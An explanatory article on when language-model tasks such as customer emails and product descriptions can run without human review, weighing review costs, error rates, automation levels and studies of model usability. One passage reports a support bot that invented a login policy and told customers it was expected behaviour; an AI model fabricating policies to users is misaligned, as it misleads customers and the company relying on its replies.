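# Criteria for deciding when a language-model task can be fully automated without human review

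## What it means to automate a language task without review

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies, public bodies and universities use language models to answer correspondence, translate documents, summarise records and write advertising. Automating one of these tasks without review means deciding that nobody will read the model's text before it goes out. For example, if a model answers customers' letters without review, the customer is the first person to read each reply.

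In everyday speech, people say they have automated their email even when they still read every draft a model writes. Engineers have long used the word more strictly. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did the work. Under that definition, if a person must approve every draft a model writes, the drafting is automated but the task of answering customers is not.

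### Task, step, output, error and review

A task is recurring work that produces something somebody uses, such as answering an online shop's customer emails. An output is one product of that work, here a reply to one customer. Most tasks have several steps. Answering a complaint about a missing parcel, for example, involves reading the message, finding the order, looking up the shop's rule on late deliveries, choosing between a refund and a replacement, and writing the reply.

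The acceptance standard is the stated quality an output must reach for the shop to use it unedited. For these replies, it might require correct facts about the order, an offer the shop's rules allow, and a civil tone. An error is a fault that leaves an output below the standard, so a clumsy sentence may be harmless in a note about a parcel but an error in a press release.

Review means that a person checks an individual output before anyone uses it, and may correct or reject it. A manager who reads last week's replies on Monday is not reviewing them, because the customers have already acted on them. An employee who clicks "send" on draft after draft without reading them is not reviewing them either. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a course text on language-model systems, lists internal notes that somebody will check later among its examples of full automation.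 Those notes count as reviewed only if the check happens before a colleague relies on them.

Aalto University also distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. A shop may require a supervisor to approve every large refund because it wants a named person to be accountable for the money. That reason would still apply even if the model never made a mistake.

Reviewing an output is also different from reviewing the steps behind it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI, sorts steps into three modes: manual, augmented and automated. A person does manual steps alone. AI does both augmented and automated steps, but a person verifies the results of only the augmented ones. In the paper's example, a data scientist lets the AI fetch data, run an analysis and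 draft a report, then checks only the report. Long chains are attractive because the final check takes the same effort however many steps precede it. But the chain succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply, so three steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a correct result about 86% of the time.

In the shop, this means an employee can review every reply while nobody reviews the order lookup. If the model opens the wrong order, the employee sees a polite, coherent message about somebody else's parcel and will catch the mistake only by looking up the order again.

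Demirer and colleagues allow automation only inside such a chain. A person always verifies the last step, so every finished output in their model is checked. That restriction suits their question, which is how firms bundle steps into jobs, but it excludes by definition any reply a model sends to a customer without a person reading it first. Companies do send such replies, so the definition of "automated" has to include them.

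### Four arrangements

The shop can organise its correspondence in four ways that people often confuse.

| Arrangement | Who writes the reply | What a person checks before sending | What a person checks after sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | An employee | The employee's own text | Whatever the shop checks in any staff work |
| Full review | The model | Every reply | Nothing further is necessary |
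| Sample checks | The model | Nothing | A sample of replies |
| No checks | The model | Nothing | Nothing |

If a person reviews every output, the task is human-supervised, or what economists call augmented. If a person checks only a sample of the outputs, or none, the task is automated, because the shop uses the outputs without a person checking each one.

A task with sample checks still counts as automated, because the person checking measures the process and does not protect the individual customer. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 replies a month, and an employee reads 500 of them afterwards and finds ten wrong. The manager can now estimate that 2% of replies are wrong, which implies about 190 more wrong replies among those the employee didn't read. The sample may also miss rare errors altogether. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 replies has only about a one-in-ten chance of turning up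 among 500.

Real workflows mix these arrangements. An employee and a model may work on a difficult letter together, each responding to the other's changes. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate mode called collaboration. Here it counts as full review as long as the employee reads the final version. A shop may also let the model answer simple questions directly and hold the rest for an employee. Irons and colleagues point out that when an organisation needs far more output than its staff can handle, some cases will run without a person, whether people and AI split the load, people set rules in advance, or people decide on whole batches.

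### Three claims about one email

People say that the model can do a task like this, that it saves time, and that nobody needs to check its output. They often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others. To see how the claims differ, suppose that an employee of the shop needs six minutes to answer an email from scratch and one minute to prompt the model and check a draft, and that four out of five drafts meet the acceptance standard.

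In that case, the model can do the task. It produces acceptable replies, usually on the first attempt, and a good demonstration is enough to show this.

"The model saves time" compares two amounts of labour, and Demirer and colleagues give the condition exactly. Let $t^M$ be the time a person needs to do the step by hand, $t^A$ the time to prompt the model and check one attempt, and $q$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. A worker who keeps trying until a draft passes needs $1/q$ attempts on average, so the model saves time whenever

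$$\frac{t^A}{q} < t^M.$$

In the shop, the left side is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 minutes, compared with six minutes by hand. The condition is easy to meet. Even if only one draft in five were acceptable, the employee would spend five minutes on average, which is still less than six. Economists use "exposure" for an estimate that a model could greatly shorten a task. This is a claim of the same kind, so a high exposure rating does not establish whether anyone could drop the review.

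Saying that nobody needs to check a model's drafts means that even the unacceptable ones can be sent as they are. Under full review, each unacceptable draft takes the employee another minute. Without review, a shop that handles 10,000 emails a month sends 2,000 wrong replies if 80 drafts in 100 are acceptable. If the model improves to 99 in 100, the time per email under full review falls only from 1.25 minutes to 1.01, but the number of wrong replies sent without review falls to 100. An improvement that hardly matters to a shop with reviewers can therefore determine whether another shop can do without them. Whether 100 is few enough depends on what those replies contain, since a mistaken promise of a refund costs the shop more than an unnecessary apology.

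The arithmetic for full review also holds only if the employee recognises every bad draft, and some bad drafts read very well. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in *Fortune*, describes how users of Cursor, a coding assistant, wrote to customer support because it logged them out when they switched devices. An email from "Sam" told them that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot with no employee behind it, and it had made up the policy. Users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a co-founder apologised publicly and said that the company was investigating a bug.

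The reply answered the question intelligibly and took no employee's time. Its wording would not have alerted a reader who did not already know the company's login rules, so a reviewer who saw only the text might well have passed it. One incident from 2025 cannot establish an error rate, least of all for current models, but it shows how a system can satisfy the first two claims and fail the third.

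### Why the question is economic

Once a model writes the replies, most of what the shop still pays for is the human check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts the median US wage for this work at $21.53 an hour in May 2025, or about 36 cents a minute. OpenAI charges enterprise customers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its model GPT-6.2 Sol, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If the model reads 2,000 tokens (the email, the order record and the relevant rules) and writes a 300-token reply, the draft costs 0.7 cents. At OpenAI's list prices for developers, the same draft would cost about 3.5 cents with GPT-6 Astra and less than a twentieth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens, but even ten times the output would raise the cost of the GPT-6.2 Sol draft to only 3.4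 cents.

Six minutes of manual work costs the shop about $2.15 in wages. With full review, each email takes 1.25 minutes of an employee's time, which costs about 45 cents, and the model adds less than a cent. Wages are therefore about 98% of the cost of a reviewed email. At 10,000 emails a month, review takes about 208 hours and the total cost is about $4,500. These figures exclude employer costs beyond wages and the cost of building and maintaining the system, which the shop pays with or without reviewers.

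Review accounts for most of the remaining cost, which is why managers want to drop it. But moving from manual work to full review has already saved about $1.70 per email, and dropping review can save at most another 45 cents. The shop comes out ahead only if the errors its reviewers would have caught cost less than 45 cents per email on average.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. In their account, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result has a floor set by human time and the delay before mistakes appear. They argue that generative AI first succeeded commercially in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can verify these in seconds. As models take on longer and more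 consequential work, verification becomes the scarce resource. They expect firms to release unverified output when automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable, because the firm collects the gain while others bear part of the harm.

This is a theoretical argument about where the economy is heading, and it does not show that a particular shop spends too much on reviewers. A one-minute check on a six-minute task is practical, and showing the order next to the draft may shorten the check by saving the employee a search. The argument applies more strongly where a proper check takes nearly as long as the work itself, as when a reviewer must reread every source behind a long summary.

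### Levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels, from fully manual control to a machine that completes the entire task without human intervention. Between these extremes, the machine may suggest or decide, and the person may decide, approve or veto. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. He adds that critics faulted it for giving designers no guidance, which was never its purpose. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was intended to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four kinds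 of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each can have its own level, so the shop might let the model find orders unsupervised and leave every refund decision to an employee. According to Irons and colleagues, the levels remain contentious, partly because they do not describe how people and machines actually work together.

The point on the ladder that matters most for review is where an output stops waiting for a person. The veto levels are hard to place on either side of that point. If the system sends each reply after ten minutes unless an employee stops it, review happens only when somebody reads the reply within those ten minutes, which may not happen on a busy afternoon.

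### The parts of the decision

To make its decision, the shop has to sort its tasks by how much of each a model could take over, then find out how many of the model's outputs for each candidate task people could use unchanged. An average alone is not enough to determine this. The shop also needs to know whether the model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, whether a reader can trace its statements to a source, and whether it can trust a second model to grade the outputs. These measurements go out of date as new models appear, and the change is easy to track in two tasks, translation and writing persuasive text.

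The decision also depends on what review costs, what errors cost, and how many errors a reviewer catches, since a check that misses most errors is worth little. An organization may release the outputs that look safe and hold the rest for review, if it can reliably tell them apart. A law or professional rule may require human review regardless of cost. Some tasks will still be close calls, and for those the organization needs criteria and a fair idea of how much evidence supports those criteria.

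## How tasks are sorted into automated and human-supervised

Before the shop measures any outputs, it has to choose which tasks to consider for automation. Suppose it is considering product descriptions. For a wool jumper, an employee reads the supplier's data sheet, which lists the fibres, sizes and washing instructions, and spends 20 minutes turning it into a paragraph for the website. The shop could estimate how much time a model would save, go through a checklist of features that favour or count against automation, or look at how other people already use models for such work.

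### Exposure ratings

Economists use exposure ratings to estimate how much of an economy's work language models might affect. For a widely cited set, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted them with these labels:

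| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse |
| E1 | A chat model alone could cut the time by at least half |
| E2 | A chat model alone could not, but software built on top of it could |
| E3 | The saving depends on image capabilities (the researchers merge this label with E2 in their analysis) |

The human annotators put about 15% of tasks in E1 and 47% in either E1 or E2. Interpreters and translators had the largest share of directly exposed tasks of any occupation, at 76.5%, and public relations specialists had 66.7%. These figures reflect what people expected of early-2023 models, and new ratings would probably put more tasks in E1.

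Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because annotators could interpret it easily. The larger problem for the shop is that a task can belong in E1 whether or not a person reviews the output. If the model drafts the jumper's description and an employee spends five minutes checking it against the data sheet, the task takes five minutes instead of 20 and belongs in E1. If the shop publishes the draft unread, the task takes almost no time and also belongs in E1. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not separate uses that help workers from uses that displace them.

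An annotator sometimes has to decide whether a task needs review before choosing a label. For example, if a proper check took 12 minutes, the model would save 40% of the time and the task would miss the time-saving cut-off, but it would easily clear the cut-off if no check were needed.

The saving counts only if quality stays equivalent, which the researchers define in a footnote to mean that a third party, typically the recipient, "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". If a description says a jumper is machine-washable but the data sheet says "hand wash only", the description passes this test because the customer notices nothing wrong and has no reason to care who wrote it. The customer then ruins the jumper by machine-washing it. The shop's acceptance standard therefore has to refer to the data sheet.

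Ratings of single tasks are also fairly noisy. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% to 82.1% of them, depending on how the researchers combined the labels. For E1 (direct exposure) alone, agreement was 80.8%, but the humans and GPT-4 each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to roughly a third of the tasks that the humans labeled E1. The two agreed much better on whole occupations, but the shop is deciding about a single task.

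Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements systematically, but they noticed where humans and the model tended to get "stuck". This happened with work for which a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as counselling. It also happened with work that would require several people to change their habits, such as negotiation, and work that existing technology already handles, such as making reservations. The counselling example matters for review because a model can draft a counsellor's letter in seconds, but none of the four labels indicates that a person is supposed to take responsibility for it.

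The annotators knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and a more recent survey suggests that this matters. In the June edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) reported asking roughly 9,700 users of its Claude model what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context. Experienced people may have harder duties, so the gap does not prove that they judge the model better. Still, the shop would do well to ask the person who writes the descriptions.

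### Criteria checklists

A checklist starts from the features of the task and leaves the time saving aside. Irons and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compiled 18 criteria from earlier research for choosing between automation, augmentation and collaboration. Several describe the task itself:

- whether it involves a decision
- how complex it is, and how much one case differs from the next
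- how much uncertainty the worker faces
- whether it depends on knowledge that nobody can easily write down

Other criteria concern people, such as whether workers need to keep the skill, whether they enjoy the work, and whether a mistake would have serious consequences. The rest concern why the organisation wants AI, for example because it needs to do far more of the task or maintain its accuracy.

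An answer scores 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved and 4 if it favours collaboration. The researchers multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add up the results. The weight is 3 for high stakes and excessive workload, 2 for ethical reasons and enjoyment, and 1 for all other criteria.

For the jumper, most answers would favour automation. The task has one source and few steps, nothing changes while the employee writes, and the shop has hundreds of products waiting. Perhaps four of the 18 answers would favour a person, because products differ, nobody knows for certain which wording sells, the house style is hard to write down, and the facts have to stay accurate. If the product were a child's car seat, only the answer about stakes would clearly change.

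Irons and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, then tried the checklist on three kinds of scientific work at their agency. They divided each workflow into three steps.

| Step | Total score | High stakes? | Recommended mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph museum specimens | 16 | Yes | Automation |
| Judge whether a protein crystal has formed | 24 | No | Augmentation |
| Transcribe specimen labels | 25 | Yes | Augmentation |
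| Check the transcribed labels | 29 | Yes | Augmentation |
| Choose the first crystallisation conditions | 30 | No | Augmentation |
| Check the genome data | 30 | No | Augmentation |
| Choose follow-up crystallisation conditions | 35 | No | Collaboration |
| Find genes in a sequence | 35 | No | Collaboration |
| Work out what the genes do | 35 | No | Collaboration |

The ranking looks sensible, with routine work at the top and open-ended research at the bottom, but the only step that came out as suitable for automation was one the researchers had rated as high-stakes. All six low-stakes steps kept a person involved. Even with triple weight, the answer about stakes can be outweighed by the other 17. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some factors may override the total. Their example is an ethical reason for human control, which could rule out automation whatever the other answers are.

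The total also mixes reasons for wanting automation with reasons for thinking it safe. Overloaded staff count in favour of automation as much as high stakes count against it. A backlog of 400 descriptions gives the shop a good reason to want to drop review, but it doesn't affect whether the drafts are correct.

The trial also doesn't establish a cut-off score. The researchers chose the three modes by looking at gaps between the total scores, and no step scored between 16 and 24, so it is unclear which mode a score of 20 should indicate. They did not test the modes by automating any of the steps and counting the errors. Two researchers scored each step. For about 20% of the scores, they began with opposite answers, such as yes and no, and settled the difference by discussion. For another 15%, they differed by one level and took the average. The interviews did not specifically cover risks or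 ethical issues, so the answers on stakes rely on what the experts happened to mention. The researchers present the checklist as preliminary and suspect that following it mechanically would be too simple.

The checklist's age matters less than one might expect, because its criteria deliberately leave out what any particular AI system can do. The exception is the criterion on unwritten knowledge. Irons and colleagues count such knowledge against automation partly because rule-based systems cannot handle it, but a language model can imitate a house style from a few dozen old descriptions. The complexity criterion has held up better, though they cite research finding that people have more difficulty spotting and correcting an AI's errors as a task grows more complex. A shop that follows the checklist would therefore assign reviewers to the work where they are likely to miss the most errors.

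### Severity, reversibility and observability

"High stakes" covers three things that the shop would do better to consider separately. Severity is how much harm a wrong output does once somebody uses it. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo that harm. Observability is whether anyone will notice the error, and how soon. Irons and colleagues ask one yes-or-no question about serious consequences and don't ask separately about reversibility or observability.

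Three errors in product descriptions show why it is useful to consider separately how much harm an error does, whether it can be undone, and how soon someone will notice it. If the description calls a navy jumper black, the first customer to notice sends it back, and the shop corrects the page in a minute. If it says "machine wash" for a hand-wash jumper, the harm is still small, but the wool shrinks permanently, and some customers will blame their washing machine and never tell the shop. If the description of a child's car seat gives the wrong weight limit, the harm could be grave, and the error might be discovered only after an accident.

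All three errors arise in the same task, with the same model and the same kind of data sheet. The shop should therefore classify the parts of "writing product descriptions" separately. It could have software copy washing instructions straight from the data sheet, publish the rest of each clothing description without review, and have an employee check every description of safety equipment.

Sample checks also catch only the errors that the checker can see. An employee who reads a sample of published descriptions without the data sheets will find clumsy sentences but miss wrong washing instructions. Similarly, a month without customer complaints is good evidence that the colours are correct but poor evidence that the weight limits are, because customers can't easily see when a weight limit is wrong.

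Reversibility matters for the decision to automate as well as for the model's output. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making after handing it to AI. That requires keeping people who know how to do the work. Moon and Boudreaux are concerned about a gradual loss of human control across society, and a shop whose staff can no longer write its jumper descriptions is a mild case. But if the shop's only copywriter leaves, it loses the person who could take over when the model fails and who is best able to check the model's drafts. Irons and colleagues include the same consideration as a criterion about maintaining skills.

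Some of these criteria recur in studies with quite different aims. The CSIRO checklist includes norms that call for human judgement, which Eloundou's raters also had difficulty with. Knowledge that is hard to write down is on the checklist too, and Anthropic's survey respondents mentioned it. These criteria are therefore reasonable to ask about, but none of the studies measures how complex, uncertain or consequential a task can be before unreviewed errors become unacceptable. The only numerical cut-off, Eloundou's 50%, is a convention about time saved.

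The shop can supply its own numbers for severity, reversibility and observability. Severity is the average cost of a wrong description, and reversibility is the share of that cost the shop could still avoid after publication. To measure observability, the shop can plant harmless errors, such as a wrong colour name, and record the share that somebody reports within a month.

### Records of actual use

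Anthropic's *Economic Index* tracks how people already divide work with a model. It uses large samples of requests to Claude, which Claude itself sorts into types of interaction. In the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), "automation" covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user also gives Claude feedback as needed. "Augmentation" covers learning, working on a task together over several rounds, and validation, in which users ask for comments on their own work.

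The shares differ between Claude.ai, where people type into a chat window, and the API, the interface through which companies' own software sends requests.

| Sample | Claude.ai, augmentation | Claude.ai, automation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | No figure |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Sharply lower |

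The API figure for August 2025 comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report. The Claude.ai shares for February 2026 come from a third-party summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The drop in API automation comes from the March edition of Anthropic's report (Anthropic, 2026). The latest edition, from June, gives no overall split, so the February shares are the most recent.

The last column is based on single requests and responses, without what came before or after, so it can't show what share of business outputs nobody checks. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests that outputs go unchecked when it states that API output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems", and some of it certainly does. But if the shop's software requests 400 descriptions overnight and queues them for an employee to read in the morning, the records still show 400 directive requests.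 Later rounds of revision are also missing from the records, which probably makes API use look more automated than it is.

The chat records have a similar gap, since they don't show what users do with an answer outside the chat window. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the study that introduced these categories, notes that users may edit answers there, so the true share of augmentation may be higher. It also found that most directive conversations were for writing and other content generation, and people can easily paste such text into a document and rework it. An employee who asks for a jumper description, reads it carefully and finds nothing to change leaves the same record as one who publishes it unread.

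The categories do not correspond to human review, even in principle. Anthropic's June edition gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, although the user must have read at least one draft to ask for the change. An employee may spend five rounds improving a description with Claude and then publish the last version without reading it, yet that conversation counts as augmentation. In validation, the model checks the person's work, rather than the person checking the model's.

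How people delegate also depends on the product they use. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. The median session in Claude Code, a tool designed for longer independent work, had one human prompt, although the requests were similar. Marketing content is a similar kind of writing, and 80% of the conversations that produced it were for work. A business that moved its copywriting from chat to Claude Code might shift from "augmented" to "automated" in the statistics even if its staff reviewed the copy as carefully as before.

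Reducing the shares to a single label for each task loses more information. Demirer and colleagues use Anthropic's data to label each task automated or augmented, depending on which share is larger. They label one task augmented because 48.23% of its conversations were augmented and 47.87% were automated.

Even if the labels were perfect, common practice would be weak evidence that a task is safe to automate. In November 2025, when about three-quarters of API use counted as automation, Claude judged 49% of API tasks successful, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. These success rates are a model's own assessments and predate the current models, but they are no evidence that people delegate most where the results are best. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less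 than newer users and went back and forth with the model more, though Anthropic had earlier suspected the reverse. The difference may partly reflect who signed up early and who stayed.

Researchers have to study the people who receive the outputs to learn whether anyone reads them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents' work in response, which suggests that much of the output goes unread. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, so the amount of unread text there is a poor guide to the amount at a shop. To judge whether employees read its own product descriptions, the shop can check its publishing system, which records when each draft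 arrived, what an employee changed, and how many seconds passed before someone published it.

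## Judging whether an output can be used as delivered

The most direct way to judge whether an output can be used as delivered is to ask people who know the work whether they would use it unedited. A publishing log can show that employees approve drafts after four seconds, but not whether the drafts deserved approval. Three large research projects have collected expert judgments of finished outputs since 2025. Their results range from under 16% to 74%, even for fairly recent models, largely because the judges answered different questions about different kinds of work.

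### Ratings by experienced workers

The project that covers the most tasks is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the FutureTech research group at MIT. The researchers began with the O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a model would save at least 10% of the time. They used GPT-5 to turn each task into short scenarios containing all the facts a worker would need. They then had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer each scenario in at most 700 words.

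The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The raters had at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic, then scored five models' answers to it by how a manager would view them. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial or complete rework |
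| 4–6 | Useful after major (4), moderate (5) or minor (6) edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's output |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's output |

When deciding whether outputs need review, the important boundary is between 6 and 7, because somebody has to find even a minor fault before correcting it. In one scenario, a waiter must write three separate bills for one table because the till has failed. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3 for it. One model put $6 on both, overcharging each party by $3.24 with tax. The bills were tidy and the columns added up, so a reader who didn't work out the split would have approved them.

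The share of usable answers depends considerably on the acceptance standard. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% at least matched an average worker, and 27% were superior. Requiring average quality instead of the bare minimum therefore excludes only about 10% of all answers, while requiring better than average excludes another 23%. The shop could reasonably accept an ordinary reply about a late parcel, but an ordinary advertisement may not be worth publishing.

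### Short and long tasks

Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve relating success, meaning a score of at least 7, to the time $T$ that a person would need for the task:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, and the left side is the log-odds. The paper does not give the unit for the time $T$, but minutes fit its results. For the median task, which takes 165 minutes, the formula gives 60%, the same as the overall average. If $T$ were in hours, it would give 71%.

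For the 20-minute jumper description, the logarithm is 1.30, the log-odds are 0.67 and the probability is 66%. For a task that takes a person 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, the log-odds are 0.11 and the probability is 53%. The other columns below come from the corresponding curves for the higher standards.

| Human time | At least sufficient | At least average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 59% | 34% |
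| 20 minutes | 66% | 56% | 31% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

The success rate for the shop's six-minute emails is only 16 points higher than for a week-long project. Task length matters far more in some other research. Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of −0.27 with one of −1.08 for software and research tasks that METR, an AI evaluation group, tested. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times as long would lower the rate to about 53% on the flatter curve and 34% on the steeper one.

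Errors in the raters' time estimates could make the curve look too flat. But the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, and the researchers consider errors that large implausible. They think the kind of task matters more, because software work often has one correct result, unlike most office work.

The format of the answers may also contribute. One week-long scenario asks for a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm, including the curriculum, the selection criteria and a plan for measuring results. A worker would presumably produce more than 700 words in a week. The researchers point out that 84% of answers stayed under 600 words, so the 700-word limit rarely forced a model to stop. But a good outline is much less than a finished programme, so the 53% figure is a poor guide to whether a model could do 40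 hours of work.

Success also varied with the type of job. It was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%, where the ratings covered written tasks and not the repairs. It was 63.9% in office and administrative support, which includes customer service, and 57.4% in arts, design and media, which includes translators and copywriters. The office figure is an average over several hundred different tasks, so the shop can't use it to estimate the success rate for its own emails.

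Model size also matters, particularly for short tasks. The paper estimates that models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would succeed on about 71% of 20-minute tasks, compared with about 61% for smaller models. The gap shrinks to about five percentage points for 40-hour tasks. A shop that picks a cheap, smaller model for its emails may therefore lose quality on the tasks where a larger model helps most.

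### Progress from 2024 to 2025

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Across tasks of different lengths, Mertens and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, a pace at which the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

They also estimate that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This describes the same improvement, although it sounds much faster. Because the curve is so flat, doubling the length of a task lowers success by only about two percentage points, which a small gain in quality can offset. The failure rate is more useful for the shop because its emails aren't getting longer, and Mertens and colleagues also prefer that measure.

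The newest models in the study date from August 2025. If the trend continued, a model released in December 2026 would succeed on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. For 2030, the researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% for most tasks, which they consider an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. At those rates, 300 to 1,200 of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails would still get unacceptable replies.

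The main findings changed little as the data grew. In the preliminary version of March 2026, based on about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues estimated the best models' success rate on tasks of three to four hours at about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 and 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The July estimates imply about 57% and 69% for the same tasks, so the success rates are higher but rose slightly more slowly. The range across job families narrowed from 47–73% to 49.8–69.0%, as often happens when small samples grow.

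### Why a 70% average is not enough

If a model wrote 10,000 replies a month to the shop's customers and 70% met the acceptance standard, the shop would send 3,000 unacceptable replies a month without review. Even so, a person might not need to read them all.

Whether the shop can send some emails without review depends on how the failures are distributed. The same 30% average could arise in two ways. Every email might carry a 30% risk of failure, in which case no group of emails is safe to send unreviewed. Or the model might always succeed with questions about delivery times and opening hours and always fail with disputed refunds, in which case the shop could automate the easy questions and have employees handle the refunds. Mertens and colleagues collected roughly one answer per model for each scenario, so their data cannot show how reliably a model would repeat a success.

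An average also doesn't show how bad the failures are. No more than about a tenth of all answers scored below 4, so at least three-quarters of the failures needed edits rather than a fresh start. This is a good reason to use a model when people review every answer. But the scale measures how much work an answer needs, which may have little to do with the harm it would cause. If a reply promises a refund of $500 instead of $50, an employee can correct it by deleting one character, but sending it uncorrected could cost the company $450.

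The scenarios also made the work easier than it often is in practice, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. The models received every relevant fact in the prompt. A model at the shop first has to find the right order and the current returns policy. If it finds the wrong ones, it may write an excellent reply that doesn't apply to the customer's case.

Finally, the raters scored no answers written by people, so these data don't show how many employees' replies would have scored at least 7. The comparison matters because the shop already sends employees' replies without a second person checking them. If 5% of those replies are wrong, it would be odd to demand perfection from a model, unless its mistakes are more harmful.

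### Comparison with an expert's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work tasks and includes a human comparison. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, modelling them on their own work in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work, called the deliverable. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

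For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request with two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess the author because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable was at least as good as the expert's. In the first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI. This score does not cover the several newer models OpenAI has since released.

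It would be a mistake to read 74% as the share of outputs that are good enough to use, or 26% as an error rate. To see why, suppose that two equally good experts compete and that a share $t$ of their comparisons end in ties. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If 14% of comparisons are ties, an expert who is exactly as good as the competition wins or ties 57% of the time and loses 43%, although most of the losing deliverables may be usable. Measured against that 57%, GPT-5.2 Pro was well ahead of the experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 had been somewhat behind.

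A comparative standard can also be too lenient. If the expert misread the request, a model can win with a deliverable that is wrong, but less so than the expert's. An absolute standard, such as "the reply states the correct refund", would reject both. The shop needs an absolute standard to know how many wrong replies it will send, and a comparison to know whether that is more than its employees would have sent.

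The win-or-tie rate also doesn't measure how serious a failure is. In the 2025 round, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. An ugly table and an invented sales figure count equally as losses, but a firm might be happy to send out the ugly table unread and be badly hurt by the invented figure. To estimate the share of severe failures, a firm has to also ask its judges what would have happened if somebody had used each rejected output.

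Two of the experts agreed in their verdicts only 71% of the time, so at a firm with several reviewers, whether an output passes may depend on who checks it.

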